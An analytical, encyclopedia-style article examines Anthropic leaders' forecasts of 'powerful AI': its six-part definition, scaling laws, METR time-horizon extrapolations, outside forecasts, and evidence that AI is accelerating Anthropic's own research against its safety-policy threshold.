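# Anthropic leaders' forecasts of powerful AI and its consequences

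## What Anthropic's leaders mean by powerful AI

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company whose leaders have repeatedly forecast since 2024 that AI more capable than the best human experts may arrive around 2026 or 2027. They expect it to bring large medical and economic gains, but also the loss of office jobs and, if things go badly, catastrophe. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls such a system "powerful AI" and has given the term a fairly specific six-part definition. Whether the forecasts are right depends a good deal on that definition.

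### The company and its speakers

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. They had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over differences about its direction on safety, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, code and carry out tasks on a computer. Its leaders therefore sell the technology they make forecasts about. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. That legal form requires it to balance its shareholders' returns against a stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according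 to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Three of the co-founders matter most here. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did research in biology and neuroscience and was later OpenAI's vice-president of research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is a theoretical physicist. Jack Clark was a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the United Nations' telecommunications agency. He still writes Import AI, a newsletter with more than 100,000 readers. In March 2026 he became Anthropic's head of public benefit and took charge of a new unit for studying the risks of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).

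Anthropic shares Amodei's view of powerful AI. When it launched Clark's institute, the company pointed to his description of powerful AI and said that such AI was "coming far sooner than many think".

Most of the argument is in four essays that Amodei published on his own website:

- *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024): a picture of the benefits if everything goes right, written to give people something to hope for as well as something to fear.
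- *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026): a map of the risks with a plan for meeting them, written to "jolt people awake".
- *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026): proposals, mostly for American lawmakers, to help slow-moving law catch up with fast-moving AI.
- *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): a three-step plan for slowing the rate at which companies make their models more capable.

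### The six properties

Amodei defines powerful AI in the 2024 essay. He has in mind a model that is probably similar in form to today's LLMs, though it could have a different design or consist of several models working together. It must have all six of the following properties.

Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. By intelligence he means general problem-solving, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, though he grants in a footnote that researchers dispute whether any such single ability exists. The standard is very high, and it is easier to apply to proofs, which are either valid or not, than to novels, whose quality critics could dispute for years. Because he says "most" fields, a model that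 was weak in a few could still qualify.

In Amodei's description, powerful AI can act as well as answer questions. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take instructions from them, all with more skill than the most capable humans.

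Someone can also give the model a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the task on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. This matters because a model that needs a person to approve every step can work no faster than that person.

The model exists only on computers, but through them it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment, and in theory it could design its own. Amodei is not forecasting humanoid robots, and powerful AI could exist even if no machine could do manual work such as repairing a boiler. The model could still do laboratory science by planning experiments for a lab robot or a graduate student to run.

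The next property is the number and speed of copies. Training a large model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but running one copy takes only a small share of them, so the same cluster can run millions of copies once training ends. Amodei noted that this number matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based that range on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models tend to run slower and better chips tend to run them faster, and until then the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Two million copies at ten times human speed could in theory do as much thinking as twenty million people, but they would often have to wait for the physical world and existing software to respond.

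Finally, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of copies specially trained for particular jobs. By collaborating, they could divide up a project too big for any one of them, as a research institute does. Amodei assumes that AIs would collaborate about as well as humans do. This is a substantial assumption, because organising millions of workers is hard even when all of them are clever.

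The six properties don't cover the model's goals or whether it can build its own successor. Amodei writes that such a model would still be limited by slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and physics. He gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenuity but too little data from accelerators. More intelligence might not help them much, except perhaps in getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

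Fifteen months later, Amodei repeated the six properties almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so it is fair to judge his later forecasts by them. The same essay also refers more loosely to AI that is better than humans at "essentially everything" and "more capable than everyone". Taken literally, those are stronger claims than the definition, which covers most fields and only work that can be done through a computer.

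### "AGI" and the country of geniuses

AI of roughly this kind is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Amodei dislikes the term, which he calls imprecise and laden with "sci-fi baggage and hype", and prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". His objection is partly about tone. He thinks talk of uploaded minds and space exploration leads people to take claims about AI less seriously, and he is put off by company leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation.

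He summarises the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". "Geniuses" stands for the intelligence, "country" for the millions of copies and their ability to organise, and "datacenter" for the lack of a physical body. The phrase works fairly well as a summary, but it omits the speed and the ability to work for weeks without supervision.

The phrase "country of geniuses" has become better known than the list it summarizes. Quartz counted it twelve times in the January 2026 essay, but by then Amodei was using it differently. In 2024 he treated the country as a workforce that people could set to work on disease and poverty. In 2026 he asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, have appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. They can take ten mental steps for every one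 that anyone else takes. The five risks in that essay start from the question of what such an unknown foreign power wants. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since the motives of the AI "geniuses" might be anything from completely obedient to alien.

Some critics see little difference between this image and the term that he rejected. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that firms such as OpenAI revived the idea of AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. It counts Amodei's "country of geniuses" among the images that AI firms use in this way. The criticism seems stronger against the phrase than against his definition, because one can check, at least roughly, which of the definition's six properties a particular model has, and the phrase provides no test that definite.

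### Scaling laws and time horizons

Two measurements come up again and again when Anthropic's leaders argue that powerful AI is near.

Scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI models improve predictably as computing power and training data grow. Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues quantified this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), before Anthropic existed. They found that a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of a text, fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the loss by about 11%.

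Amodei now states the regularity much more broadly than as a claim about predicting text. He writes that as developers add computing power and training tasks, AI systems get predictably better "at essentially every cognitive skill we are ...". The claim rests on a decade of rising test results. Scaling laws are observed patterns rather than laws of nature, however, and the trend could stop. Using them to predict a calendar year also requires assumptions about how fast computing power will grow and how much practical skill each drop in prediction error will add.

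A time horizon is easier to relate to ordinary work. It is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. Testers estimate it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and running the model on the same tasks. The best-known figures come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In January 2026 Amodei cited its estimate of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model.

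The time horizon counts the hours a human would need for a task, and the model may finish far sooner. Succeeding half the time is also a modest standard, since an employee who failed half their assignments would not keep the job. Still, the time horizon is the closest measure we have of one part of the definition, the ability to work alone for days or weeks. It is a much weaker measure of other parts, such as writing novels, laboratory work and cooperation between millions of copies of the model.

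### Predictions, scenarios and warnings

People use the word "prediction" for three rather different things in Amodei's writing, and they need different tests.

In January 2026, Amodei gave powerful AI a decent chance of arriving within one or two years and a very strong chance of arriving within the next few. Because he spoke of chances, the outcome will test his forecast only loosely. In October 2024, he had said that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer, so its failure to arrive in 2026 would not prove him wrong. Amodei separates the arrival of the technology from its effects on society, which may take a few years longer. This is how he can expect AI "more capable than everyone" in one or two years and yet spread the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five.

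Nearly all of *Machines of Loving Grace* is a conditional scenario. Amodei assumes that powerful AI has arrived, without discussing when it will, and asks what the next five to ten years would bring. He fits 50 to 100 years of biological progress into that period, which starts only once powerful AI exists, so a shortage of new cures in 2026 is not evidence against him. Readers can already examine how he reasons from his assumption to its consequences. The 50 million geniuses of about 2027 are also a scenario, which Amodei introduces with the word "suppose". He says that nothing in the same essay should communicate "certainty or even likelihood", although this fits poorly with the "very strong chance" he gives a few paragraphs later.

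Later forecasts can also leave out the "if". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, counting from September 2026. He had previously counted from the arrival of powerful AI. The two forecasts agree only if powerful AI is almost here.

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that he had spoken about job losses so that policymakers and companies could adapt, not to be a "prophet of doom". He wrote the January essay to jar people and start a public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In 2024, he had argued that he emphasized the dangers because people's choices can greatly change the odds of the harms, whereas market forces will bring the technology and many of its benefits more or less regardless.

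Warnings are hard to score as predictions. If governments act and the harm never comes, the warning has worked, but from outside it looks like a failed prediction. The person who gave the warning can also claim credit for any disaster that doesn't happen. Some of Amodei's warnings are easier to score because they contain a dated prediction. His warning about entry-level jobs gives a share of jobs and a span of years, which anyone can compare with the employment figures, whatever his reason for publishing them.

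## The argument that powerful AI is one or two years away

Amodei made his case about the timing of powerful AI in a few paragraphs of *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he wrote that the subject "deserves an essay of its own". His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Scaling laws have held for about a decade. Public opinion swings between "hitting a wall" and the latest breakthrough, but Amodei sees a "smooth, unyielding increase" underneath.
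2. The increase has recently reached expert work. Three years earlier, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026 it was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers Amodei knew were handing over nearly all their coding. He reports similar rates of improvement in biology, finance and physics.
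3. If this continues, which he calls "not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.
4. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next models, which should bring the date closer.

The third step only supports a forecast of "a few years". To shorten that to one or two, Amodei relies on the fourth step and on what he calls an intuition. He says he can "feel the pace of progress" from inside Anthropic. He had seen unreleased models, so his intuition is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

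The argument also has a gap, because a rate of improvement gives a date only if we know how far there is to go. AI went from school arithmetic to research mathematics in three years, which is very fast, but that doesn't show how much harder it is to get from there to Nobel-level work in most fields.

Progress has not been all that smooth either, though it has lately sped up, which favours Amodei's forecast. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 models it had trained since 2022, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This need not contradict scaling laws, which relate error to computing power rather than time. But anyone who had projected the 2022–2025 trend forward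 would have been badly wrong about 2026, and a trend that can speed up this abruptly could presumably slow down abruptly too.

### The dates so far

Amodei and Anthropic have given dates or ranges of years on at least eight occasions, but not always for the same level of capability. In 2023, Amodei was talking about something well short of powerful AI.

| When and where | Forecast | Hedge | Implied date |
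|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | In two or three years, a model that seems like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation | It could happen by then | 2025–2026 |
| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" | It could take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| November 2024, interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman | 2026 or 2027, if one extends the curves | He did not fully trust the extrapolation | 2026–2027 |
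| January 2025, World Economic Forum in Davos | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years | It might take somewhat longer | 2027 or soon after |
| March 2025, Anthropic's submission to the White House science office | Anthropic expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | None on the date | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026, Amodei's essay on risks | "as little as 1–2 years away" | "could also be considerably further out" | 2027 to early 2028 |
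| February 2026, second interview with Patel | Roughly even odds within one to three years | About 90% within ten years | 2027 to early 2029 |
| June 2026, Amodei's essay on policy | Likely if scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer" | The "if" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The medical forecast in his September 2026 essay also implies that powerful AI is very close.

The forecast date slipped by about eleven months over a fifteen-month period. The middle of the range was around the start of 2027 in the March 2025 submission and around the end of 2027 in the June 2026 essay. This is a crude comparison between two statements, but it suggests that the expected wait for powerful AI was shrinking more slowly than time was passing. Amodei's wording also suggests this. In January 2026 he described his 2024 essay as having already put powerful AI as little as one or two years away, and he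 was still using that figure fifteen months after the essay.

This should probably not count much against him, since most of the early statements gave only the earliest date he thought plausible. He may even have become more confident when he moved from calling 2026 possible to calling 2027 or 2028 likely. The March 2025 submission is harder to excuse in this way, because in it Anthropic told the government what it expected, not just what might happen.

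He has mostly given the probability in words, such as "decent chance" and "very strong chance" in the January essay. The February interview is more useful because he gave even odds within three years and 90% within ten. That leaves about 40% for the years in between and 10% for later. On those figures, it would not be surprising if powerful AI took until the early 2030s to arrive, which is easy to miss when people quote only the near date.

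### A worked extrapolation

METR's time horizons supply numbers that Amodei's sketch lacks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon among public models at about 27 hours in November 2026, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, the wait for a horizon of H hours is

months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27).

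Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's Ajeya Cotra notes in a personal post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. A doubling time of seven months is close to that older pace.

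| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months: September 2027 | 18 months: about June 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months: autumn 2028 | 43 months: mid-2030 |

Amodei's definition requires a model that can work alone for days or weeks. On the faster trend, models would reach a horizon of one 40-hour week in about two months. They would reach a month-long horizon within his June 2026 window on either trend, though only just on the slower one. A year-long horizon would come after the window on both trends.

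Errors in the starting figure have a limited effect on the forecast dates. METR (2026) reported in March that its error bars often spanned a factor of two in each direction, but with exponential growth an error of that size moves each date by only one doubling time. The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

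However, the result for a single new model is weak evidence. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the top horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she decided that her guess had been much too low. By November the figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess, though on a harder set of tasks.

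Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes, so models needed little improvement to get from one to the other. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of length added a fairly steady amount of difficulty. This unevenness is a reason to distrust trends that include the range from two to 30 minutes, but it matters less for the recent trend, since the top horizon was already about an hour in March 2025.

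The longest horizons in the table are also much longer than the tasks METR used for most of the year. In March, none of its roughly 230 tasks took people more than 30 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people.

### Where the extrapolation could fail

#### Reliability

The 50% standard is a particular problem for long projects. Suppose a project has ten stages and a failure at any stage ruins it. A model that gets each stage right half the time will finish about one project in a thousand. At 80% per stage it finishes about one in nine, and at 99% about nine in ten.

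Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends largely on whether someone can easily recognise a success. Five independent attempts at a task with 50% odds produce at least one success 97% of the time, and anyone running millions of copies of a model can make five attempts at each task.

#### Tasks that are easy to score

Ease of checking also matters in training. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can score the attempts, as it can for proofs and much code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

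METR's own tests of judgment give some support to that warning. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the group's actual work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of ability.

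In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei grants that AI's strengths differ from a person's, but he thinks AI is advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so the weak areas should catch up before long. The METR and Epoch work tests don't refute this, because they measure how good models are now, not how fast they are improving. A model could fail Epoch's standard in November and pass it the next summer. Epoch's finding about acceleration does concern speed, and I think it is the better evidence against him.

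#### Benchmarks and real work

Companies have begun to publish how well AI does on their own work, and the results are well below those on the benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running its models. This suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's research, about a tenth of METR's figure. If AI improves as fast on real work as on the benchmark, a tenfold gap delays the forecast dates by about a year.

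In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the problem is much worse than this. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as those Google observes. Each ratio amounts to only about five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. His more damaging point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the gap would widen every month and the dates above would be much too early. But four months is a short record, and Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, which he criticises for not publishing it.

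#### Data and computing power

Practice tasks are one way to make up for the limited supply of human writing. But the tasks that developers can most easily produce in bulk are those a computer can score, so using them may make models' abilities even more uneven.

Computing power could also become a constraint. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of the cost of training, so companies could expand it very quickly. Once it makes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total, and the doubling time might rise back towards seven months. METR's figures up to November showed no sign of this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shortened his timelines that month but still thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

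#### Learning on the job

A new employee may be of little use in the first week and very valuable after a year, but current models retain much less from one job to the next. Patel argued in 2025 that this was the main obstacle, and gave even odds that AI would learn at work as easily as a person does by 2032. Amodei answered in their February 2026 interview that broad training and the ability to take in very long inputs might be enough without such learning. METR's tasks can't really settle this disagreement, because a skilled outsider has to be able to do them without months of experience in the organisation.

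### Outside forecasters

Much longer timelines were normal among AI researchers until recently. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 and asked when machines would outperform humans at every task without help. The pooled answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. That standard is stricter than Amodei's, since it includes physical work, and the survey predates most of the progress described here. Forecasts were also shortening quickly, as the 50% date in a similar survey one year earlier was 2060.

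OpenAI is closer to Amodei but a little more cautious. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, and an AI that can do AI research under human supervision might still fall well short of powerful AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has changed its forecasts a good deal. In spring 2026 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The group had been relying on METR's time horizons, but by August it saw "huge weaknesses" in that method, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace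 the engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be. People also disagree about whether the horizons should double faster over time. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

Its November forecast predicts faster progress than Amodei's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would require at least as much mental ability as powerful AI. In February, Amodei had given roughly even odds that powerful AI would arrive within a period ending in early 2029.

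This agreement is weaker support for Amodei than it looks. The biggest reason the group changed its mind was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Amodei and the AI Futures Project are therefore relying partly on the same observations of one company, and few outsiders can examine those observations.

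## AI systems that build their successors

The speed-up that METR studied at Anthropic matters because the results of AI research can speed up further AI research. A company uses its current model to write code and run experiments, so it finishes the next model sooner. If that model is better at research, it can do a larger share of the work on its successor. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

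Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement can look inconsistent because they use the term in two ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, a stage the company had not reached. In September Amodei used it for the whole loop and wrote that it was starting to happen. These statements can both be true, since the loop can be running while full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, is still some way off.

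Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a new model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In 2023 Anthropic's staff were copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot. By mid-2026 they were giving goals to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. These agents could run code and pass hours of work to other agents, but Claude was still much worse than people at choosing the goals.

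### Warnings from Anthropic's leaders

In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark wrote that within a few years AI had gone from being useless for AI development to improving parts of the next system with growing autonomy. He admitted to being deeply afraid, but did not predict when the next stage would come.

In December 2025, Kaplan told The Guardian that humanity would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves. He said an AI about as clever as its makers would build a cleverer one, which would build one cleverer still, and nobody would know where the process would end. He worried that people might lose control of such systems, and that the wrong people might gain control of them.

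Kaplan treats this as a decision that people have yet to make. Amodei wrote about it in January 2026 more as a trend already under way. He said the loop had started and "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next autonomously, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028. Clark is the only one of the three to have given a probability. He told Axios in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with Amodei's "may" but much easier to score.

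By September, Amodei thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He gave this as one of two reasons for proposing a slowdown, and wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all".

### The bottleneck formula

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the research it does. Suppose that a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so

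overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 40% of a one-year project ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 years, an overall speed-up of only about 1.56 times. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, because the other 60% of the work would take 0.6 years even if the AI were instantaneous.

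| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last few percentage points matter most if the AI is very fast. Going from 95% to 99% raises the limit from 20 to 100. The loop could therefore stay fairly weak for years and then strengthen abruptly, without any sudden jump in the models' abilities.

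Anthropic has already run into one such bottleneck. Claude writes so much code that reviewing it now limits what the staff can do. The company also has far more ideas and prototypes than it can pursue.

### Anthropic's own figures

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Amodei had predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the increase in lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

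Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Under the bottleneck formula, doing that half eight times faster gives a speed-up of only 1.8. But the formula assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work, and when code becomes cheap they may write more of it, for instance to run experiments that were previously too much trouble. Kwa therefore used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard model in economics in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another:

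output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 (√8) times the output. Kwa also noticed that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers could never have usefully written more than twice as much code as before. They wrote eight times as much, which suggests the bottleneck is looser than the simple formula implies.

This inference holds only if the extra code is useful, which it may not be. AI may use more lines to do the same job. Researchers may also write programs that they would not have bothered to write by hand, or write programs for fun. When Kwa assumed that AI's code was 1.83 times as long as it needed to be, and that AI helped less with the most important code, his estimate fell to roughly 1.8 to 2.1. His central guess was about 2.5.

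Staff gave a higher figure in March 2026, when Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A METR experiment in early 2025 gives good reason to doubt such estimates. Experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but they took 19% longer with it, as METR (2026) noted in a February update. METR thinks programmers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, but its newer data are very weak evidence of how much.

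### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR tried to measure the acceleration more directly. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

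METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It based this partly on evidence it could not publish. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

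The 1.9 figure is fairly sensitive to how the data are analysed. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the newest internal models rule that reading out, but outsiders cannot test them.

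METR's estimate of the cause is less certain than its estimate of the pace. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation, but it thought other causes had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Most of its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, as are its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

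There are reasons both to doubt and to trust that judgement. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. But METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were unlikely to be looking to confirm an existing belief.

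METR did not find full recursive self-improvement. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for automated research that marks when the loop has become serious. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it without such a model if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce further acceleration.

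In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR was able to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate for that indicator, but few readers would have guessed how close it was to two.

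METR criticised this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR (2026) had also objected to the previous report in a review published in May, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about automated research, partly because it had relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

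*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus, over which the company changed its position. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model.

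The threshold reasonably allows for expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old, and a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Companies also have a legal reason to warn broadly in a prospectus, since investors may sue over an omitted risk. The statement of 10 November is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its next models, but only weak independent evidence that the belief is right.

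In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further than the company, concluding from METR's public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress alone. She had not seen the redacted evidence.

### What could hold the loop back

#### Computing power and experiment time

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips and take time. A training run that lasts three weeks will last three weeks however quickly Claude wrote the code for it. Kwa quotes a rough rule from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, for how this limits the gain:

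research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

With computing power held fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires making them 3.5 times as productive.

Cotra thinks that even this is too low for a doubling of overall progress. Models become more capable through better algorithms and more computing power for training. AI has not made that computing power grow faster, so she reckons algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. If researchers and experiments matter about equally, the gain in labour must be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

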